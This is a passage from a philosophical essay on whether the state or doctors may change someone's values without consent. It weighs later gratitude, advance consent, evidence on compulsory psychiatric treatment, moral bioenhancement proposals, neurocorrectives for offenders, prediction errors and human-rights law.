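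A thorough enough change to someone's values will always make them approve of it, as it did with Sally, who woke up endorsing the desire to kill. The man would also have approved of being left alone. Without the drug, he would still have valued honour a year later and been glad that nobody had tampered with him. Since he would approve of either outcome, his approval can't show which was better.

People can also face a choice they will regret either way. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Cheragh is thinking of writing a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise and she will wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had.

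Later approval is better evidence when the person judges by a standard she already had. A girl whose father pulls her out of the road will thank him because she never wanted to be hit by a lorry. If he makes her practise the violin for six years, she may thank him only because the practice gave her a taste for music. He may still have been right to insist, but her thanks don't prove it. The man already had a set of values when the doctor replaced them, so his thanks prove even less.

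Jon Elster described a subtler way for circumstances to produce approval in *Sour Grapes* (1983). People can lose a desire because they can't satisfy it, usually without noticing why, like the fox in the fable who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called the resulting preferences adaptive. He distinguished this process from deliberately training oneself to want what one can have, and from learning through experience. If a woman whose husband forbids her to work says she never wanted a job, her preference may be adaptive. If she later works for a few years and then chooses to stay at home, she has learned something about what she likes.

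An adapted preference can be good to have. A runner who loses the use of his legs after a driver hits him is better off if he stops longing for marathons. His contentment is real, but it does not excuse the driver.

### Dax Cowart

*On Distinguishing Justifiable from Unjustifiable Paternalism* (Kopelman, 2004) describes the case of Dax Cowart, who suffered burns to 67 per cent of his body in a gas explosion. When he reached the hospital, he demanded that the staff let him die. He was disoriented and hallucinating, so they had good reason to treat him until he could think clearly. Over the following months he became articulate and still refused treatment, but they continued it. Two psychiatrists found that he was capable of making his own medical decisions. He eventually agreed to surgery on his hands because he thought it was the quickest way out of the hospital.

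Cowart later became a lawyer who defended patients' rights. He said he was happy to be alive, but that his doctors should have respected his refusal and that the result was not worth what he had suffered. His doctors had expected him to recover some sight and the use of his hands, but he had predicted his limitations more accurately than they had.

If researchers had asked Cowart only whether he was glad to be alive, they would have counted him as a success for compulsory treatment. Pettigrew similarly argues that people who have been nudged should say whether they are glad of the nudge, as well as whether they are glad of what they chose. Cowart's view of his treatment also deserves more weight than the drugged man's thanks, because he had insisted in hospital on controlling his own life and judged his doctors by the same standard years later.

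### What patients say after compulsory treatment

Psychiatrists sometimes expect patients to be grateful later for treatment they refused, an expectation known as the "thank you" test. *Coercion in psychiatric care* cites a review in which between 33 and 81 per cent of involuntary patients later thought their admission was justified or the treatment had helped. The range is wide partly because whether the admission was justified and whether the treatment helped are different questions.

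*Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* reports results from ten European countries. After three months, 847 of 1,353 patients, or 63 per cent, approved of their admission. Approval was 58 per cent among those whom staff had forcibly medicated and 65 per cent among the others. But the researchers had interviewed only two thirds of the patients in the study, so the true overall figure could be anywhere from about 42 per cent, if all the missing patients disapproved, to about 75 per cent, if they all approved. *Psychiatric patients' attitudes towards being hospitalized* describes an English study in which 40 per cent approved after a year, but that figure covers only 96 of the original 778 patients.

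The evidence on anorexia is thinner, although it bears more directly on changes of value. *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* (Yan, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) lists "retrospective gratitude" among the main arguments for coercive treatment, but only three of the 40 papers reviewed were empirical.

The clearest count comes from Guarda and colleagues (2007), in *Perceived Coercion and Change in Perceived Need for Admission*. They asked 139 patients with eating disorders on admission, and again two weeks later, whether they believed they needed to be in hospital. Of the 46 who did not say so at first, 20 had changed their minds, including 14 of the 34 with anorexia. No adult in the study was under a legal order, though many patients had come under pressure from others. Among the minors, whose parents had admitted them, only 3 of 16 changed their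 minds. Patients answered on a five-point scale and the researchers counted the middle answer as a denial, so moving up a single point could count as a change of mind. Patients who came to agree that they needed to be in hospital did not necessarily approve of the pressure that put them there, and the patients' sense of having been coerced did not fade.

Watson, Bowers and Andersen studied 66 patients whom courts had committed for treatment of an eating disorder. According to the summary of *Involuntary Treatment of Eating Disorders* (2000), the majority later affirmed that their treatment had been necessary. *Involuntary Treatment of Patients with Eating Disorders* (2001) reports only that "many" did so, "anecdotally", when they spoke to the treatment team on leaving. Many of these patients remained under a legal order as outpatients, so they had a reason to please the team. Surveys also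 miss the patients who die. Watson and colleagues cite a British study in which 12.7 per cent of detained patients had died after an average of 5.7 years, compared with 2.6 per cent of voluntary ones. The detained patients may have been more ill to begin with, so the difference does not show that detention caused any deaths.

Interviews give a better idea of what patients approve of. For *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion* (2010), Tan, Stewart and colleagues interviewed 29 young women who had anorexia or had recently had it. All of them accepted compulsion to save a patient's life, and many were later grateful for it. Only two had been under a formal order, although 15 described having lost their freedom to choose. Most thought formal compulsion would not help when life was not in danger, because a patient has to take part in her own recovery.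 Their gratitude therefore supports keeping someone alive much more than it supports forcing her to change what she wants.

People can also be lastingly harmed by treatment they later approve of. For *Living and leaving a life of coercion* (2023), Mac Donald, Gustafsson and colleagues interviewed seven Danish women who had each been treated involuntarily between five and more than a hundred times, with measures such as tube feeding and restraint. The women generally came to see the treatment as necessary, but most also described effects close to trauma, such as nightmares or a fear of touch.

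A clinician cannot infer from these figures that a particular patient will be grateful, and a large minority of patients probably won't be. If a patient approves of the treatment afterward, the clinician should ask what she cared about before she became ill. A woman who always wanted to be a vet, and is glad she lived to become one, is judging the treatment by a standard that did not come from it.

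### Consent given in advance

Consent given before a change avoids the worst problem with later approval, because the change can't have produced that consent. When Odysseus ordered his men to keep him tied to the mast, he also expected to agree with the order again once the Sirens were out of earshot. He opposed it only while he could hear them.

Parfit described a harder case. A young Russian socialist who will inherit great estates plans to give the land to the peasants. He fears that wealth and age will weaken his ideals, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, he tells her that if he ever loses his ideals, she should regard him as no longer existing. In middle age he does ask her to revoke it. Parfit suggested that she might feel bound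 to the young man she married, and think that the older one couldn't release her from the promise.

If the older man is a different person, it is unclear what right the young man has to bind him. If they are the same person, the older man's change of mind may be as much his own as the ideals were. The document can still be reasonable, because it gives away land and protects the peasants, but it would not entitle his wife to use drugs to restore his socialist ideals.

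People can also choose foolishly for their later selves. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Erik's pension scheme offers him a trip to a terrifying theme park when he is ninety, for £50 now. He would love the trip today but will probably hate it at ninety, so it would be silly for him to decide by his current tastes.

Advance consent has most authority when the person has already lived with both sets of values. The Russian had not, because he had never been rich and middle-aged. A woman who has recovered from anorexia knows what it is like to want thinness above everything, and she can ask her doctors to treat her if she relapses, even if she objects then. Such requests may not be rare. Watson and colleagues cite research on psychiatric patients who had at first objected to their commitment. Most later said they would want to go back to hospital if they became dangerously ill again, which both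 approves the earlier treatment and consents in advance to more.

### Which self has authority

If the only aim is the man's own good and he can judge for himself, he should be able to use his present values to veto any attempt to replace them. He already exists, but the grateful father will exist only if the doctor creates him, and failing to create that father doesn't wrong him. If later gratitude could override the veto, people would have a better excuse the more completely they altered someone.

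The man can have a veto and still misjudge how he will feel at sixty. His mother can ask him to give some weight to the interests of his older self, who may have bad knees and grandchildren he isn't allowed to see, but she can't make the decision for him.

Once a person's values have changed, the new values also count. If the man's family discover the drug the next morning, before he has lived by his new values, they have a strong case for reversing its effects, especially if he had said beforehand that he would want this. After ten years he will have made friends and brought up children as a man who doesn't care about honour. The doctor wronged him and should be held responsible, but a second doctor who secretly restored his old values would wrong him again.

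## Forcing a change to protect others

Suppose the man with the insulted family means to kill his neighbour. Mill's principle allows force to prevent harm to other people, so it no longer protects him as it did when he was risking only his own life. But the principle does not specify what kind of force a judge should use. The judge could lock the man up or ban him from the neighbour's street, and leave him wanting revenge as much as ever, or could order a doctor to alter him so that he stops wanting it.

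If the man wants revenge on his neighbour all his life but never acts on it, his wish harms nobody else, so preventing harm to others gives no reason to remove it. But confinement is hard on him too. During twenty years in prison he would lose his trade and miss his children's childhood, whereas a drug that worked might let him go home within days. Even a judge who wants to use as little force as possible has to decide whether prison or the drug involves less.

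### Making everyone more moral

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu are the best-known advocates of moral enhancement by biological means, such as drugs or genetic changes that would make people behave better. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they argue that humans can now wipe out life on Earth, and that moral education alone will probably not prevent this.

Persson and Savulescu begin by claiming that harming is easier than helping. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by ploughing into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many. Scientific progress is giving more people access to more powerful weapons, and among billions of people a few will want to use them. Persson and Savulescu think the most important moral dispositions are altruism and a sense of justice. They believe both have a biological basis, partly because identical twins resemble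 each other in these traits. They conclude that medicine could in principle strengthen both, but admit that suitable techniques are not imminent.

In an earlier paper, which *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes, they said that safe enhancements should be obligatory, "like education or fluoride in the water", because the people who most need them are the least likely to take them.

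The bioethicist Parker Crutchfield argues in *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert* that a compulsory moral enhancement programme should also be secret. He assumes that enhancement is safe, effective and necessary to prevent "ultimate harm", which would kill everyone or leave the survivors with lives not worth living. If one person could soon cause such a disaster, everyone would have to take the treatment. Crutchfield classes the programme as public health, where officials may restrict liberty more than a doctor treating one patient can, for example by imposing a quarantine. Doctors would give children the enhancement along with their vaccinations, without telling them or their parents. If people knew about it, some would refuse, and the programme would protect everyone less well.

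Crutchfield recognises that readers who find a secret programme unacceptable may instead conclude that enhancement should be voluntary, or that nobody should use it. That seems the better conclusion. Under two of the ethical frameworks Crutchfield draws on, officials should be open about a programme or justify it publicly, which they can't do while hiding it. Secrecy would also make it harder to discover that the treatment was unsafe, because parents who noticed a change in their daughter would not know she had been treated. The few people who knew about the programme would also be deciding what counts as moral for everybody else.

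In any case, the argument hardly applies to the man, because he threatens one neighbour, not all of humanity, and a locked door would stop him.

### If the state may imprison, may it treat?

A different argument concerns ordinary crime. Some courts already require sex offenders to take drugs that lower testosterone, or addicted offenders to take a substitute for their drug, often as a condition of early release. Critics object that a prisoner who must choose between treatment and more years in prison cannot freely consent, while others reply that he can. Douglas (2014), in *Criminal Rehabilitation Through Medical Intervention*, questions the shared assumption that the state needs his consent.

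Most people think the state may lock up an adult who has committed a serious crime, though locking someone up against his will would ordinarily be very wrong. To keep actual prison conditions out of the comparison, Douglas imagines a humane prison that restricts where people go and whom they see but exposes them to no extra risk of assault or disease. He asks why, if a crime can make someone liable to years in such a prison, it could not also make him liable to an injection that helps to reform him.

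Committing a crime evidently weakens people's rights to move about and to choose their company, so Douglas's opponent, who objects that an injection invades the body, has to show that the right against injection is harder to lose. Douglas imagines two women who each carry a new strain of Ebola. The authorities can stop Jill from infecting others only by quarantining her for three months, and can stop Jane only by giving her an injection that will not cure her. Both refuse. Douglas does not find it clear that forcing the injection on Jane would require a graver threat than confining Jill. He also doubts that an injection usually does more harm than prison, which can end careers and relationships.

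Elizabeth Shaw, a critic of this argument, gives the example of Joe, who sometimes loses consciousness while driving. He lives in a remote cottage and needs his car to see his friends. Shaw thinks the authorities should ban him from driving rather than forcibly inject him with a drug that would keep him conscious. Douglas (2016), in *Nonconsensual Neurocorrectives and Bodily Integrity*, agrees about Joe but denies that a driving ban restricts him the way prison would. The state may also stop a poor man from driving a dangerous car, even if he can't afford a better one.

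Shaw also cites a study in which psychiatric inpatients tended to prefer compulsory seclusion or physical restraint to compulsory treatment. This is some evidence that patients can find treatment worse than confinement, although a few hours of seclusion are not comparable to ten years in prison. Barn (2016), in *Can Medical Interventions Serve as ‘Criminal Rehabilitation’?*, points out that the argument also depends on imprisonment being justifiable. Some philosophers would abolish legal punishment, and they could take Douglas's comparison as a reason to reject both imprisonment and compulsory treatment.

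Douglas concludes only that an appeal to the body does not by itself rule out compulsory treatment, so other objections to such treatment remain possible.

### The freedom to do wrong

The philosopher John Harris objects to moral enhancement partly because he worries about freedom. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, he argues that moral enhancement must consist largely of improving how people think. He describes the space between knowing the good and doing it as "a region entirely inhabited by freedom", and fears that biological enhancement would make wrongdoing impossible instead of giving people reasons to avoid it.

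Persson and Savulescu reply that enhancement would not reduce freedom, whether or not earlier causes determine what people do. If causes do determine it and people can still be free, enhancement only causes them to more often do what they think is good. If people are free because nothing fully determines their choices, enhancement can't fully determine those choices either. Enhanced people would act for the same reasons as the most moral people do now.

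This reply works best for weakness of will. A woman who believes she should help the poor, but keeps spending the money on shoes, might gladly take a drug that strengthened her sympathy. The man, however, thinks revenge is right, so a drug that only helped him do what he thought right would make him more dangerous. Sally, too, was doing what she thought good when she killed George. To make the neighbour safe, the drug would have to change what the man thinks right or what he cares about, and the claim that enhanced people simply do what they already think good more often does not apply to such a change.

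In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) defend a more extreme thought experiment, the "God Machine", a computer that monitors everyone's mind and intervenes only when someone is about to commit an atrocity such as murder, torture or rape. It then makes that person change their mind or forget the plan. People could still cheat on their taxes and learn from the experience. Harris calls the machine "horrific" and compares living under it to slavery. Persson and Savulescu answer with Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov, who asks why people should know good and evil if that knowledge requires a child to be tortured.

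They are surely right that the freedom to kill the neighbour is worth much less than the neighbour's life. But they don't count such a device as moral enhancement, because it doesn't make anyone a better person. With the machine in place, the man could still want revenge for the rest of his life. Their defence of the machine rests on the harm to victims. That harm is a reason to stop him from attacking, but it is a reason to change his values only if nothing less will stop him.

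The machine is also more objectionable than a locked door, because it interferes with the man's decision. If it makes him forget his plan, he won't know that somebody stopped him, so he can't complain to a court as he could if he had found the door locked.

### Altering a mind and confining a body

Douglas thinks the most promising reply to his own argument appeals to a right to mental integrity, meaning a right against interference with the mind. *Criminal Rehabilitation Through Medical Intervention* notes that Jane's injection would only stop a virus, while an offender's is meant to alter his mind.

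Such a change seems graver than confinement in one respect. A prisoner keeps the values and judgement he needs to protest, appeal, or come to see that he was wrong. If a court later finds that it convicted the wrong person, it can't return the years, but the same man is still there to receive an apology and be angry about what happened. A man who has lost a terminal value may see nothing to complain about, so officials would hear few complaints even if they had used the power badly.

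Douglas raises two difficulties. The first is that prison changes minds too, and solitary confinement may even cause hallucinations. The second is that people influence one another's minds all the time without violating anybody's rights, so the right would need careful limits.

The effects of solitary confinement are a good reason to restrict it, but they don't make it more acceptable to change a prisoner's mind on purpose. The other difficulty is more serious, but the difference between persuasion and manipulation suggests a possible limit. The right could protect competent adults from being deliberately changed, without their consent, in ways that bypass their judgement. It would then forbid the drug in the coffee but allow the uncle's talks, or a compulsory meeting where the man listens to the neighbour's daughter.

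Some treatments would be less serious violations than others. Methadone, for example, can reduce an addict's craving for heroin without changing his love for his children or his opinion of the police. If he hates the craving, he may ask for the drug himself. *Do Criminal Offenders Have a Right to Neurorehabilitation?* argues that offenders have a moral right to be offered treatments that act on the brain. An offer also suits a prisoner who would rather change than spend ten years in a cell, provided the sentence was fair. If a judge adds five years to make the prisoner ask for the drug, the prisoner is responding to a threat.

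### Whom the psychiatrist serves

A psychiatrist would probably have to give the treatment, and psychiatrists owe their loyalty to the patient. If the judge sends the man to a clinic for the neighbour's benefit, the psychiatrist is serving the neighbour instead. McConnell, Broome and Savulescu (2022), in *Making psychiatry moral again*, recall how Soviet psychiatrists treated political opposition as a symptom of schizophrenia and used the diagnosis to justify locking people up. Psychiatrists also have no special insight into morality, and patients who expect to be lectured may stop confiding in them. In England and Wales the law lets doctors detain and treat some mentally disordered patients because they endanger others, but the purpose is to reduce the danger, not to correct the patients' moral views.

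McConnell and colleagues nevertheless think psychiatrists should sometimes address those views, though normally they should help a patient live by his own views. One of their examples is a jealous man who shrugs off his violent outbursts at his former partner. In therapy he remembers how his father's rages frightened him, realises that he is frightening his own son, and revises his opinion of the outbursts.

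That approach fails with another of their patients, who resembles the man with the insulted family. He grew up in gangs, worked as an enforcer, and believes that violence is justified to secure respect. During a prison sentence he became psychotic and seriously assaulted another inmate. He has since recovered from the psychosis but still holds the belief. When his psychiatrist points out that by this rule he will deserve less respect when he is old and weak, he accepts that as one of the drawbacks of ageing. His view contains no contradiction for him to resolve.

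McConnell and colleagues would let the psychiatrist try to change such a view under two conditions. The view must be unreasonable in the philosopher John Rawls's sense, which roughly means that it fails to treat other people as free and equal. Changing it must also serve a psychiatric purpose, as it would here, because the belief could get the patient into fights and back into prison, where he might relapse. Even then the psychiatrist should use argument, partly because a coerced change is less likely to last. The man with the insulted family meets the first condition, at least where the neighbour is concerned, but not the second, because he has no mental illness.

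Other writers would go further with people who seem to lack any concern for others. BioEdge's *For teenagers from hell, “compulsory moral neurorehabilitation” might be needed* reports a proposal to compel some violent adolescents to have treatment, possibly with drugs or brain stimulation. The proposal's supporters say treatment would protect the adolescents' families and also increase the adolescents' own autonomy by keeping them in school and out of prison.

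A treatment that gave a boy the ability to feel sympathy would add to what he can consider when he decides what to do, which is easier to defend than removing something he values. But protecting his family and benefiting him are separate justifications, and each needs its own proof. If he is not dangerous enough for his family's safety to justify the treatment, the supposed benefit to him must be enough by itself to justify forcing it on him for his own good.

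### Punishment that gives reasons

Herbert Morris argued in 1968 that people have a right to punishment because punishment, unlike therapy, treats them as persons who chose to break a rule. Jean Hampton developed a related idea in 1984, the moral education theory of punishment. *Jean Hampton's Theory of Punishment* (Dagger, 2011) quotes her view that punishment should be "an attempt, by someone who cares, to improve a wayward person".

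Hampton's theory strictly limits how the state may do this. According to Pomona College's *Hampton's Educational Theory* (2024), Hampton wants a wrongdoer to think about the moral reasons for a law and obey it for those reasons, not merely to avoid pain, as a cow stays behind an electric fence. The state may therefore make him face what he did, but it may not torture him until he seems sorry or hold him until he agrees with it. Antony Duff similarly sees punishment as an attempt to communicate with offenders and bring them to repent. He thinks respecting an offender's autonomy also means never treating him as beyond redemption.

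Suppose the man breaks the neighbour's arm, and a court convicts him. On this theory, the judge may explain why the attack was wrong and require him to hear how the neighbour, unable to lift anything, lost his job. The judge must not have him drugged, or given something to make him sick while he looks at pictures of feuds. Those methods might make him harmless without helping him understand why the attack was wrong.

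Proast's fines gave people a reason to pretend, and this kind of punishment does too if a prisoner can shorten his sentence by repenting. The state can reduce this problem by setting a fixed sentence for the crime and letting him keep his opinions, but it then loses one way to reward a real change.

Joel Feinberg objected that moral education would be wasted on many criminals, including revolutionary zealots and people who don't care about morality. The man might well be one of them. If education were the only justification for punishment, the state would have no reason to punish people it could not teach. Hampton also came to think that the theory neglected victims. She adopted a form of retribution in which punishment denies the criminal's claim to be worth more than the person he hurt. Dagger thinks she was right, but still regards moral education as one proper aim of punishment. Duff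 doubted that existing legal systems could justify punishment as communication.

These objections show that moral education cannot be the whole purpose of punishment, but not that the state may use drugs where education fails. If the man listens to the neighbour and remains unmoved, the judge can still protect the neighbour with a prison term followed by an order to stay away.

### Altering people who would have done no harm

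Altering people to prevent future crimes also requires predicting who would commit them. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 offenders would reoffend if the state left them alone, and that a test correctly identifies 80 per cent of those who would reoffend and 80 per cent of those who would not.

| | Test flags them | Test clears them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Would not reoffend | 160 | 640 | 800 |
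| Total | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |

If the state alters all 320 people the test flags, half of them would have done no further harm. The test is right for 80 per cent of future offenders and 80 per cent of harmless people. But there are four times as many harmless people, so the 20 per cent of them who are wrongly flagged equal in number the 80 per cent of future offenders who are correctly flagged. For nine in ten of those flagged to be future offenders, the test would have to be right for about 97 per cent of each group.

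The result is worse for rarer crimes. If only 50 of the 1,000 would reoffend, the same test flags 40 of them and 190 of the others, so 83 per cent of those altered would not have reoffended anyway. In a programme for the whole population, like Crutchfield's, almost no one would have destroyed anything even without the treatment.

The treatment may also fail. If it works on half of the 160 future offenders in the first example, the state treats 320 people to stop 80 from reoffending, or four for each person it stops.

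A defender of treatment could say that all 1,000 have committed a crime, so none is innocent. Douglas discusses only treatment that responds to a past crime. But an offender who would never have reoffended can still object that the treatment changed him and protected nobody.

If the state detained people on the basis of the same test, it would also hold 160 of them needlessly. These mistakes are serious, and judges already make them. But a judge can limit the detention, review it every year and release the person when the danger seems to have passed. Mistaken alterations are harder to notice. If the treatment worked perfectly, none of the 320 would reoffend, so all of them would look like successes. Researchers could estimate the number of mistakes by leaving a similar group untreated, but they could never identify which 160 people the state had altered needlessly.

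### What the law protects

International law treats holding a belief differently from acting on it. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. It lets states limit how people manifest a religion or belief when, for example, public safety or the rights of others require it. It allows no such limits on holding one, and it forbids coercion that would impair a person's freedom to have or adopt the belief of their choice. Under Article 4, states may not suspend these protections even in a public emergency.

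A state that has accepted the Covenant may therefore punish the man for attacking his neighbour, but may not force him to stop believing that a man must answer an insult. It is less clear whether Article 18 would protect him from a drug that removed only his desire to act on this belief, since the text mentions thoughts and beliefs but not desires.

A right to mental integrity could fill this gap. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects "physical and mental integrity", although it binds member states only when they apply EU law. Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel have proposed a human right to mental self-determination. Kirchmair (2019) calls the human right to mental integrity and self-determination "still weak", but holds that it should take priority over compulsory treatment of offenders' brains. Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights may also help,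 because it forbids degrading punishment. *The various faces of vulnerability* explains that this includes punishment that shows a lack of respect for human dignity.

Recent legislation on the brain has mostly concerned matters other than forced changes to people's values. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered a company to delete data it had recorded from a former senator's brain. Montana passed a law on the privacy of such data in 2025, and that November UNESCO's member states adopted a nonbinding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology.

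Some governments have moved towards more treatment of offenders. Since August 2024, judges in Louisiana have been able to order surgical castration for certain sexual crimes against children, and an offender who refuses faces extra years in prison. In May 2025 the British government announced that it would extend a voluntary scheme of libido-lowering drugs to 20 prisons, and said it was considering whether to make the drugs compulsory. The US Supreme Court's decision in *Washington v. Harper* (1990) allows prisons to give antipsychotic drugs to an unwilling prisoner if he has a serious mental illness and is dangerous, and the treatment is in his medical interest.

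By 2026, scholars had not settled the wider question of when, if ever, the state may force such treatments on offenders. It remains a subject of the University of Oxford's research project *Ethics of Behavioural Influence and Prediction*, whose publications include work from that year.

None of these measures would allow the judge to have the man's concern for honour removed, because he has no serious mental illness and has committed no sexual crime. If he threatens to kill his neighbour, a court can order him to keep away and imprison him if he disobeys.
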